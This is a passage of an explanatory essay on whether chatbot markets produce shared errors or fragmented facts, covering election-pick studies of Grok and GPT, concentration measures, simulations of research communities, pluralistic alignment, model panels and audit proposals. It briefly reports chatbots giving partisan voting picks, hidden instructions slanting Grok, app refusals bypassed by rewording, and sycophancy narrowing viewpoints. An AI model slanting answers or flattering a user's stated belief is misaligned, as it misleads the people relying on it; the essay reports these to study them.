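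The result in October 2026 was much more lopsided. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), gives the full counts. When the models picked a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time. These picks made up 66% of Grok's answers and 75% of GPT's, because both models often refused to choose. The models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

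Much of Grok's slant in this test seems to come from its web searches. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's queries. This suggests that the slant comes more from how the company set up the system than from what it learned from Republican users, although the test can't rule out that feedback contributed.

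Few voters would have seen these recommendations, because Convovo used the developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. But Parikh later got similar recommendations from the apps with simple rewording, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Parikh thinks the same preferences could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

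Republicans were the main users of Grok for fact-checking on X between February and September 2025, when Americans judged its political answers the most left-wing of any major model and it was more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. Right-leaning answers therefore seem unlikely to explain why Republicans chose it. Elon Musk's ownership and Grok's "anti-woke" reputation are more plausible reasons. This weakens the idea that users respond to small changes in a model's answers, but it doesn't rule out the spiral, because an audience attracted by a brand can still give one-sided feedback.

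We don't know whether Grok's later answers drew in more Republicans or drove Democrats away. Renault and colleagues' records stop in September 2025, more than a year before Convovo's test, and the later studies of Grok's politics examined its output and did not track who used it.

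## Which market structure best helps a society correct its errors?

People can object to a chatbot's wrong answer only after someone gets a better one elsewhere. How often that happens depends partly on how people divide their questions among chatbots, and estimates for 2026 show two quite different distributions.

ChatGPT no longer has most of the market by number of users, as Hale reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini, 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, and less than 5% for every other chatbot. These are probably shares of the sum of each chatbot's users, which would count someone who uses all three chatbots three times.

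ChatGPT is still far ahead by amount of use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the 76 billion web and app sessions on six chatbots in September. Many people apparently have Gemini or Claude but open ChatGPT much more often, though the two firms may also count differently. The session counts leave out the AI summaries above Google's search results.

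### How many independent sources does the market contain?

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. The result, H, is the Herfindahl index, and 1/H is the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. Sensor Tower's market-share figures give about 3.3 companies, and Graphite's give about 1.5.

Even these numbers overstate the variety of answers, because they treat each company's errors as independent. Suppose the public pools the chatbots' answers and gives each company a weight equal to its share. If any two companies' errors have correlation r, the formula for the effective number of sources becomes

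effective number = 1 / (H + (1 − H)r).

The table uses r = 0.56, the correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found among three leading models, and half that value.

| Market | r = 0 | r = 0.28 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite's shares of sessions | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Sensor Tower's shares of users | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Any number of equal companies | No limit | At most 3.6 | At most 1.8 |

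With Sensor Tower's market shares and a correlation of 0.56, the market is equivalent to about 1.4 independent sources. Breaking it up into a thousand equal companies would raise that to 1.8, while halving the correlation and leaving the companies as they are would raise it to 2.0. These figures are only illustrative, since the correlation comes from a single kind of test that did not include Gemini, but a competition authority that looks only at market shares would miss the correlation, which is the larger part of the problem.

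### What do rival companies share?

AI companies train their models on much of the same text. Many have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and nearly all use Wikipedia. In 2024 Reddit sold both Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts.

Developers also build on each other's models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on answers from its own R1. A customer who chose one of the Qwen-based models over the original Qwen would have been using a different company's product built on much the same foundation. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues) traces the worry about such sharing to the "component sharing hypothesis" of Bommasani and colleagues (2022), which holds that systems built from the same data or models will produce similar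 outcomes for their users.

Open-weight models make this kind of sharing easy. Retraining one costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it usually changes the model's manner and some of its answers while leaving most of what it has learned intact. When Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that China censors, it had no reason to change what the model said about Swiss voting rights. A hundred products built on one open-weight model could therefore repeat the same wrong date. These products barely show up in market shares for chatbot apps, because many people use them inside other software or run them on their own computers.

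Open-weight models also give their users protections that commercial chatbots cannot. A newspaper or university with its own copy can keep using it unchanged if the developer later slants or withdraws the model, and researchers can inspect it for errors.

Models that share chips and data centres can still learn entirely different things and give different answers, but a shared supplier that fails or comes under pressure can affect several rivals at once. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and Google. Both have invested in it, and Google also sells a competing model, Gemini. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and X on the same day, so someone who switched from one chatbot to the other that morning might have found both down.

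### When does slower agreement lead to better answers?

People have to keep pursuing different ideas long enough to learn which is better. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows with an example how a group can abandon a good idea by sharing its results too efficiently.

Four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only two of them test the new one. The new treatment really is better, but by bad luck both tests come out slightly against it. Such a result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

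After all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic one's estimate drops from 66% to 46%. They all now work on the old treatment, whose success rate is already known, so they produce no new evidence that could show they were wrong. The chance of two such results in a row is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the optimist hadn't heard about the other test, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

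Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all saw each other's results, but they took much longer. Among groups of six, bad results made about four times as many researchers switch treatments in a round in a densely connected group as in the most reliable one. A chatbot that gives every doctor the same summary of the latest trials would make the medical profession more like the densely connected group.

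The ring's advantage is real, but it disappears when the difference between the treatments is easier to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. A round of that size makes the new treatment look worse than the old one about 46% of the time. If the new treatment works 51% of the time, that falls to about 25%, and the ring's advantage in a group of six was only about 2 percentage points. At 53%, it falls to about 3%, and the advantage disappeared.

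Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication is poor advice, because a community rarely knows how hard its problem is and always has better ways to improve its search. They do think transient diversity helps in many models.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now takes a similar view. Diversity helps with hard problems but adds little to easy ones, which people can usually solve on their own. Stubborn opinions and even confirmation bias can keep rival ideas alive, but they delay agreement and can leave a community polarized. Exploring is also a public good, because the person who tests an unpromising idea takes the risk and everyone benefits if it works. People left to themselves therefore tend to explore too little. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve teamwork,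 from personal stubbornness to sparse networks, work by widening the search or slowing the spread of solutions.

A group may be able to share facts and still keep a variety of views. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave problems to networks of 16 people and varied who was connected to whom. In tightly clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that people could share evidence early and conclusions later, whereas a chatbot usually gives both at once.

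### Should every researcher use the same AI?

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated problems with far more possible solutions than a choice between two treatments. Each solution consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular instrument or make a particular assumption, so there are more than a million combinations. The value of each choice depends on several of the others. A researcher who changes one choice at a time can get stuck on a solution that no single change would improve, even though a much better combination exists.

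In each round, Lazer and Friedman's simulated researchers either tried a change of their own or copied a more successful colleague. Groups with frequent copying did better at first but worse in the end, because everyone adopted the first good solution and stopped looking for others.

O'Brien and colleagues added AI to this kind of simulation. In every round, each of 100 scientists had a 25% chance of copying a colleague and otherwise tried changing one choice at random. Scientists with access to an AI could ask it instead. The AI could change only four of the 20 choices, but it could change all four at once. Scientists accepted its suggestion only if it improved their solution.

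The shared AI copied the four choices from one of the most successful scientists. The personalized AI tried all 16 combinations and recommended the one that worked best with the user's other choices. The simulations compared communities with no AI, the shared AI, the personalized AI, and the personalized AI for only half the members. In one version, meant to represent literature searches, asking the AI replaced copying a colleague. In the other, meant to represent data analysis, asking the AI replaced trying something new.

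| How often the AI replaced the other activity | Literature search | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | Personalized AI for everyone did best | Personalized AI for everyone did best, just ahead of AI for half |
| 75% of the time | AI for half did best | AI for half did best, and no AI also beat personalized AI for everyone |

The shared AI helped at first with literature searches, but the community soon settled on a mediocre solution. In the data version, the shared AI did worst at every rate of use. Scientists' solutions also converged faster with the shared AI than with no AI.

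The personalized AI brought large gains early on, but once a scientist's four choices suited the other 16, it had little more to offer, and asking it again wasted a round. In the data version, at the high rate, scientists asked the AI in about 56% of rounds and tried something of their own in only 19%, compared with 75% without AI. When only half of them had the AI, the rest kept experimenting. They could copy the AI users' early gains and later make discoveries that the AI users could copy.

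This explanation fits the literature version less well. In that version, even frequent AI use did not affect scientists' own experiments, but it reduced how often they copied colleagues, from 25% of rounds to about 6%. The community still stalled, perhaps because scientists with poor solutions rarely copied a better one in full.

The results depend heavily on how O'Brien and colleagues set up the simulation. Their two AIs differ in more than personalization, since the shared one copies existing work and the personalized one searches for something new. A shared AI that did original research might do much better than theirs. Giving the AI to half the members also halves the number of questions, so a community in which everyone used it in moderation might do just as well. When the researchers made each choice depend on ten others instead of five, frequent use of the personalized AI became an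 advantage.

The simulated scientists also recognize a better solution as soon as they see it, so the AI can waste their time but never mislead them. The study therefore applies more to exploration in research than to checking facts, where people often accept an answer without any sign of whether it is right. Its personalized AI looks for what works in the user's situation rather than telling users what they want to hear.

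### When do competitors become more alike?

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling explained why competitors often resemble each other. In a simple version of his model, two shops stand on a street 100 metres long, and customers spread evenly along it buy from the nearer shop. With the shops at 25 and 75 metres, nobody walks more than 25 metres. But if the first shop moves to 70 metres, it gets nearly three-quarters of the customers. The other shop moves in response, and the two end up side by side in the middle. Each again serves half the street, but some customers now walk 50 metres.

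AI companies face the same temptation when they compete for the average user or for first place on the same benchmark. A company can win customers from its rivals by training its model to be slightly better at what everyone measures, but covering a neglected subject may earn it no points.

Competition can also encourage diversity when markets reward originality. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) considers people who use AI to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing.

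In a journalism version of one of the paper's examples, two newsletter writers use the same model to choose between a story that would attract 3,000 readers and one that would attract 2,000. If both pick the same story, they split its readers. A writer with no rival would always pick the bigger story. With a rival, each does best by picking it 80% of the time. Together they then average 3,600 readers, compared with 3,000 if both always picked the bigger story. They would average 3,800 if each picked the bigger story only 60% of the time, but then either writer could gain by picking it more often.

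Raghavan proves that the pattern is general in this model. More competitors, or a heavier penalty for duplication, make output more varied, but never as varied as would be best for everyone together. Even so, competition always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

To test the theory, Raghavan had six small open-weight models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish that begins with S. Players who gave the same answer split the point. For a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best choice, with a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With many players, Phi-3.5 was better, because raising the randomness of its word choice produced many different valid answers, while doing the same with Llama 3.1 produced mostly wrong ones. In every pairing of two models, some players used the weaker one once enough people were competing.

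Switching to another model changed the preferred answers much more than rewording the request did, even when the new wording asked for something nobody else would think of. The two models from Meta were noticeably alike. People who want fresh ideas may therefore gain more from trying another company's model than from rewording their request.

Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. That is plausible for novels, advertisements and investigative stories, where a copy is worth less than an original. But facts don't lose value when everyone has them, so a company gains nothing by giving a different date for an event than its competitors do. In a similar case from the paper, teachers who write homework with AI have no reason to avoid producing the same problems until some of them publish their solutions, which other teachers' students could then copy.

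Competition would still help correct factual errors if a company could win customers by being right where its rivals are wrong. Raghavan's model implies that data become more valuable when competitors lack them, which gives companies a reason to seek out neglected archives or pay for exclusive access. But if access is exclusive, other companies and the public may be unable to check what an AI model learned from the data.

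### When does accuracy pay?

The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer (2005) studied the same question for newspapers, assuming that readers like to have their beliefs confirmed. If all readers share a misconception, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate, because every paper caters to it. If readers disagree, the papers cater to different groups and slant their stories in opposite directions. Someone who reads several papers can then get a fairly accurate picture, but most readers take only one. In this analysis, variety among readers improves accuracy more than the number of newspapers does.

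Readers who care only about the truth can also reward a source for slanting its reports toward what they already believe. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006) showed this with a model in which people judge a source's quality partly by whether its reports seem plausible. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Swiss women gained the vote in 1959 and otherwise thinks it was 1971. They think a new chatbot is equally likely to be always right or to pick between the two dates at random. If the chatbot correctly answers 1971, their confidence that it is always right falls from 50% to 29%. If it wrongly answers 1959, their confidence rises to 62%. Their reasoning is sound, but because it starts from a mistaken belief, a company can lose a customer by giving the right answer.

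In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this incentive weakens when customers soon learn the truth, as programmers do when they run code a chatbot wrote. Competition also weakens it, because a rival's report can expose an error.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) later studied American newspapers and found that readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, far more than ownership did. Owners may matter more for chatbots, since xAI changed Grok's politics with a single instruction, and a national chatbot has no local readership to please. But if feedback from different audiences makes models diverge, as it did in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, chatbots' slant could also come to reflect their audiences more than their owners.

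### How do the main market structures compare?

The table compares five possible markets. E marks entries supported by measurements of real AI models or their users, and A marks those that rest on argument, simulation or the history of other media.

| Market | Independence of errors | Chance that someone notices an error | Speed of correction | Shared facts | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
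| One dominant model | Very low (E) | Low (A) | Fast once the company knows (A) | Strong, including shared errors (A) | Weak (E) |
| A few similar models | Low (E) | Fairly low (E) | Fairly fast (A) | Strong (A) | Moderate (A) |
| Many models built on one base | Low (E) | Low (A) | Slow, because altered copies miss later fixes (A) | Fairly strong (A) | Mixed (E) |
| Many independently built models | High if their sources differ too (A) | High for people who compare them (A) | Slow, one company at a time (A) | Weaker if groups choose different models (A) | Strong (A) |
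| One model tailored to each user | Low wherever tailoring makes no difference (A) | Very low (A) | Fast, but perhaps not for sceptics (E) | Mostly intact on settled facts, weaker on contested ones (E) | Weak and hard to detect (A) |

Many independently built models look best for finding errors, but every entry in their row of the table rests on argument rather than observation, because no such market exists. The models on sale today come from separate companies but still share many of their mistakes. A few accurate models whose errors are fixed quickly might serve a society nearly as well on facts that anyone can look up in a reliable record, such as a date or a drug dose. Independence matters more on unsettled questions, where there is no record to check and a wrong consensus could last for years.

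Market shares and correlated errors together determine how easily a mistake comes to light. Suppose ChatGPT answers someone's yes-or-no question incorrectly, and this person compares answers with another chatbot user. If all chatbots are right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, a rival chatbot correctly answers about 40% of the questions ChatGPT gets wrong. With ChatGPT at 81% of use, the chance that the other person has the right answer is 0.19 × 0.40, or about 8%. With Sensor Tower's shares, it is about 21%, and if the chatbots' errors were also independent, it would be 48%. A single model tailored to each user might produce disagreements too, but people who know that their chatbot adapts to them may attribute a different answer to a different question or personality.

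A dominant company can correct a known mistake for all its users at once, whereas corrections that pass from person to person are less effective. Zollman's 2025 review describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021) in which only people who have heard a false claim take an interest in its correction and pass it on, so the correction never spreads as far as the claim did. Correcting a chatbot doesn't fully solve this problem, because the company doesn't normally notify the people who already got the wrong answer.

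The case for several independent companies is strongest when someone powerful wants an error to survive. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat (2006) explain why with a model of a government that bribes the media to hide bad news. An outlet can attract a large audience by publishing what all the others hide, so the government has to pay every outlet roughly what that exclusive story would be worth. Silencing ten outlets costs about ten times as much as silencing one, unless they share an owner or a supplier that the government can pressure instead.

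In Peru in the 1990s, for example, the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of the main television channels, and kept records of the payments. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) found that a typical channel owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. Montesinos had not bothered to bribe Canal N, a cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Other channels showed the video too, and the government collapsed within months.

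## What could keep models diverse and facts shared?

A society can protect independent sources deliberately, rather than rely on oversights like the one that left Canal N unbribed. It could change how companies build models, how people combine them, or the institutions that produce and check facts. But a remedy for monoculture can worsen fragmentation, because people have fewer answers in common when models differ more. Requiring every model to give the same facts has the opposite risk, since a mistake in those facts reaches everyone.

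### Can one model represent many views?

Most post-training moves a model toward the answers that graders like best on average. *Pluralistic alignment* is training that preserves people's disagreements instead of averaging them away. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. The table applies them to an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), which asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

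| Kind | What the model does | What users read |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all reasonable views in one answer | Everyone reads the case for all three positions |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user chooses | Someone who puts people with limited mobility first gets an answer based on that priority |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people hold it | 50% read the case for broad expansion, 30% for exemptions and 20% for no change |

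Overton models are named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. They could reduce both risks because everyone reads the same answer, which includes the disagreement. Steerable models serve minorities better than an average answer does, but a user who always asks from one perspective may never see another. Distributional models keep opinions varied across the population, but each user reads only one view and can't tell that other people read different ones. They are more suitable for researchers who want to simulate a survey than for people who want to understand an issue.

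Ordinary post-training may already move models toward Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing unhelpful material and combining several possible answers into a single longer response. Readers may therefore lose less variety than the similarity between responses suggests.

Models still leave out many views, though. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 Americans write their views on questions from a set of 60 and vote on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people who agreed. Participants then rated how well answers from eight models represented their view, and a model covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The models, none newer than 2025, covered 35% to 41% of views on average.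 Taking the best of the eight answers for each group would have raised this to 69%.

The standard is strict, because people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it. Even so, when the researchers weighted views by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored below a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. People in another study also tended to see the more pluralistic models as more politically slanted. That comparison covered only seven models, so the correlation of −0.41 could easily be chance. Still, a company that wants to look neutral may prefer a bland answer to a comprehensive one.

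Sycophancy can weaken this kind of pluralism. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints after the user revealed a belief.

### Does training for variety help?

Sometimes people want many different answers from one model, as when a researcher asks for hypotheses to test. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with many valid outputs, such as different people's survey answers or a series of random draws. The model receives a description and some examples in random order, and learns to predict the next one. Since it can't predict exactly which example comes next, it does best by giving each plausible one a probability that matches how likely it is to appear.

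The researchers then gave each model 100 attempts at each of 22 tasks whose answers a program could check. Google's Gemma 3 averaged 40.5 distinct valid answers after this training, compared with 6.2 for the standard chat version. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 37.4 and 24.0. However, the researchers tested only small models, and the retrained versions did worse than the chat versions on general tests of ability and often ignored instructions about length.

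This method makes one model's answers more varied but doesn't stop rival models from sharing errors. Two companies that trained their models on the same survey data would get the same range of answers. Variety is also unwelcome when a question has one right answer.

### What should personalization leave alone?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes "bounded personalization". A company could freely adapt tone, length, format and level of expertise to the user, but factual accuracy and safety information would be the same for everyone. On topics that involve values, personalization would require safeguards such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Under a diversity rule, the system would also consider only replies that include enough different viewpoints, then choose the one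 the user would like best. A cyclist who asks about car-free streets might get a short, informal answer that still includes the case for keeping cars.

Gârbacea says a company may adapt emphasis as well as style and tone. But in CITP's test before the 2026 midterms, the small slant in ChatGPT's personalized answers seemed to come from what they emphasized. Two accurate answers can leave readers with different beliefs if one leads with a policy's drawbacks and the other with its benefits. A useful limit on personalization would therefore have to cover the choice of facts and sources, which is much harder to check than whether a date is correct.

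The proposal reduces fragmentation but not monoculture, because a mistake in the shared facts would reach every user. Pooling feedback from audiences with different politics kept copies of a model from drifting apart, but it has a similar drawback. Gârbacea's paper is a position paper with no experiments, so nobody knows how much variety such a rule would preserve or whether users would tolerate it.

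### Can a panel of models expose mistakes?

Comparing several models requires no new training. Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026, at first only for subscribers to its most expensive plans, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* describes how three models from different companies answer the same question, and a fourth combines their answers and shows where they agree and differ.

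A panel of models can flag a mistake only if its members disagree about it. Three chatbots that are each right 90% of the time would split on about 27% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent. With the error correlation of 0.56 measured for three leading models, they would split on only about 12%. Giving each model different web pages to draw on might help, since retrieval makes answers more varied.

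Showing people where AIs disagree can help them, but more AIs aren't always better. In an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions, such as whether offenders would reoffend, and could revise them after seeing advice from several AIs. Advice from three AIs improved accuracy in most cases, whether or not the AIs agreed, but advice from five that were almost evenly split did not improve it significantly.

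A panel of models reduces dependence on one model without dividing the public, as long as everyone can see the same disagreements among its models. The main objection to Perplexity's version is that the fourth model also resolves differences where it can, so it may remove a disagreement the user needed to see. AI judges also tend to favour answers that contain mistakes like their own.

### Can developers train models to make different mistakes?

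Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models can learn from the same data without all failing on the same case. Suppose three banks use models to decide on loans, and each model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. If the banks share one model, all three reject the applicant 10% of the time. If they train their models on separate data, this happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

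Banks with only one dataset can still get much of this benefit if the errors come mainly from chance during training. Training programs make random choices, such as the order in which they process the data, and a new run makes new choices. Cohen and colleagues require the training to be stable in one respect. If a program repeated the same random choices on a fresh dataset from the same population, its prediction for the applicant would stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. They prove that if a single model errs on the applicant with probability q, below one half, and k models learn from the same dataset with new random choices each time, then

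probability that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, the chance that all three reject the applicant is below 1% for at least 99% of datasets. Stability here means that a prediction depends mostly on the random choices made in training rather than on the dataset, so stable models trained with different random choices can still err on different people.

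Retraining can't make up for missing data. Suppose datasets contain an average of three members of a small group of good borrowers. About 5% of these datasets will contain none, and all the banks' models may then reject everyone in the group. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the banks need about 2.3 times as much data, and adding more models doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this need for more data. Chatbots that all learned from text without the right date for Swiss women's suffrage would have the same problem.

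Sharing a base model can also make joint failures more common. Suppose half of the possible base models cause errors on 20% of applicants and the other half cause none. Two banks that build on the same base both misjudge an applicant 2% of the time, compared with 1% if each picks a base separately.

The theorem requires stable training, which needs far more data than ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues say dividing the data among the models is usually more efficient. For chatbots, each company would then train its model on only part of the web. Few would volunteer, because their models would probably become less accurate. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no predictions with a fixed right answer, and the paper includes no tests on real models. If the approach did work for chatbots, they would contradict one another more often, which would help only people who compare their answers.

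### Who could check whether models differ?

An auditor can compare companies' errors by putting the same questions to each model, which takes only ordinary paid access. A university, a consumer organization or a government institute could do this. It would have to check the answers against reliable records and keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. The auditor should also decide beforehand how much agreement to expect from independent models, since no statistical test can settle that afterwards.

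To explain shared errors, auditors also need to know what the models learned from. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, including the web domains they drew on most. Auditors can compare two summaries to see whether the companies used the same sites, but not whether their models learned a false date from the same page.

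Comparing one model's answers across users is harder. CITP had to recruit volunteers for this, but a company could run the same test on millions of accounts. For an outside audit, the company would have to ask the model a fixed set of factual questions using real users' stored notes, then release the differences between the answers without identifying the users. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms and search engines, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. But the law covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services.

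Averages can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall average of 50% but misrepresents both groups. Auditors therefore have to check each group separately. Even a good audit could make models more alike if it became the only one, because companies might all train their models for the same test.

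### Which institutions could protect independent knowledge?

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers propose that AI agents attach a verifiable identity and a list of sources to what they produce. On request, the agents would explain how they weighed conflicting evidence and what would change their conclusion. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their records. The researchers also propose a public log of withdrawn false answers, so people misled about the Swiss vote could at least find the correction.

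These measures would give people who disagree something to examine together, but the paper acknowledges serious obstacles. Records can show who produced a claim without showing that it is true. If large developers refused to take part, people could dismiss genuine documents for lacking a record. Governments could use the identity data for surveillance. Long explanations can also make users trust a system more without checking it. A model's explanation often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

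The paper also proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and museums would maintain them as a common reference for people and AI. This would reduce fragmentation and preserve text whose diversity no model has reduced. But if every chatbot relied on one collection, its errors would spread to all of them. Several independently run collections would be safer, even if they sometimes contradicted one another.

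Someone also has to find new facts, so the paper calls for investment in journalists, librarians and scholars. In simulations where scientists with AI used it heavily, the community did best when only half of them had it, which supports keeping some of this work free of AI. Funding newsrooms doesn't guarantee that their work will be free of AI, however. The paper cites an estimate that about 9% of recently published US news articles were written at least partly by AI. Grants for original reporting would be more useful than grants based on the number of articles, though any public funding gives governments some influence over the press.

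Competition policy can keep more companies in the market, but it can also make their answers more alike. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, having earlier found that it illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google appealed in January 2026. The data could help a new company survive, but its chatbot would then draw on much the same pages as Google's.

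Public institutions can also build open-weight models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, and published what outsiders need to reconstruct its training data. Researchers can therefore trace an error to its source, which they can't do with most commercial models. But Apertus learned largely from the public web, so it may share many of the commercial models' mistakes. A government that pays for a model may also be tempted to influence its answers.

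Media law offers a precedent for limiting one company's power over opinion. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, presumes that a broadcaster has too much of this power if its channels attract 30% of television viewing over a year. The broadcaster may then have to sell holdings or give airtime to independent producers. A similar airtime rule for chatbots might require them to show a competitor's answer beside their own. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has also required EU countries to assess how major media mergers would affect the variety of sources.

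Lawmakers designed both rules for news media. An audience limit would be easy to apply to ChatGPT's share of chatbot use, but it wouldn't cover mistakes that rival chatbots share. To address those, a regulator would have to judge the content of answers, which would give the state far more power over public knowledge than an audience limit does.

### Who would decide which facts must be shared?

Bounded personalization and Overton pluralism both depend on separating questions with a right answer from questions on which reasonable people differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines an answer as correct if evidence proves it or nearly everyone agrees with it, and as reasonable if the evidence is suggestive or "significant swaths of the population would agree". These definitions conflict when many people believe something that the evidence has disproved. If a fifth of a country thinks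 a safe vaccine is deadly, a model could treat that belief as reasonable and present it alongside the correct answer as if both had merit. The paper allows for further top-down restrictions, but somebody would have to choose them.

Every candidate for that job has an obvious weakness. Companies want to please customers and owners, as Grok's instructions showed. China's rules show how a government can use the same power to suppress history. Experts sometimes agree on something false, and a public vote would reproduce popular misconceptions.

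Gârbacea points out that legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values, and suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people challenge the results. The Google researchers would involve experts, teachers and community representatives. They concede that standards of evidence differ between cultures, but suggest that people may at least agree on a transparent, decentralized procedure that can be revised.

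Such a body would do the least harm if it started with facts that have a public record, such as election dates and approved drug doses, and required chatbots to link to that record. People could then challenge a fact by pointing to better evidence. On other questions, chatbots could present the main views and the support for each. The hardest questions would be those where the two sides disagree about whether the matter is settled, such as whether a vaccine is safe.
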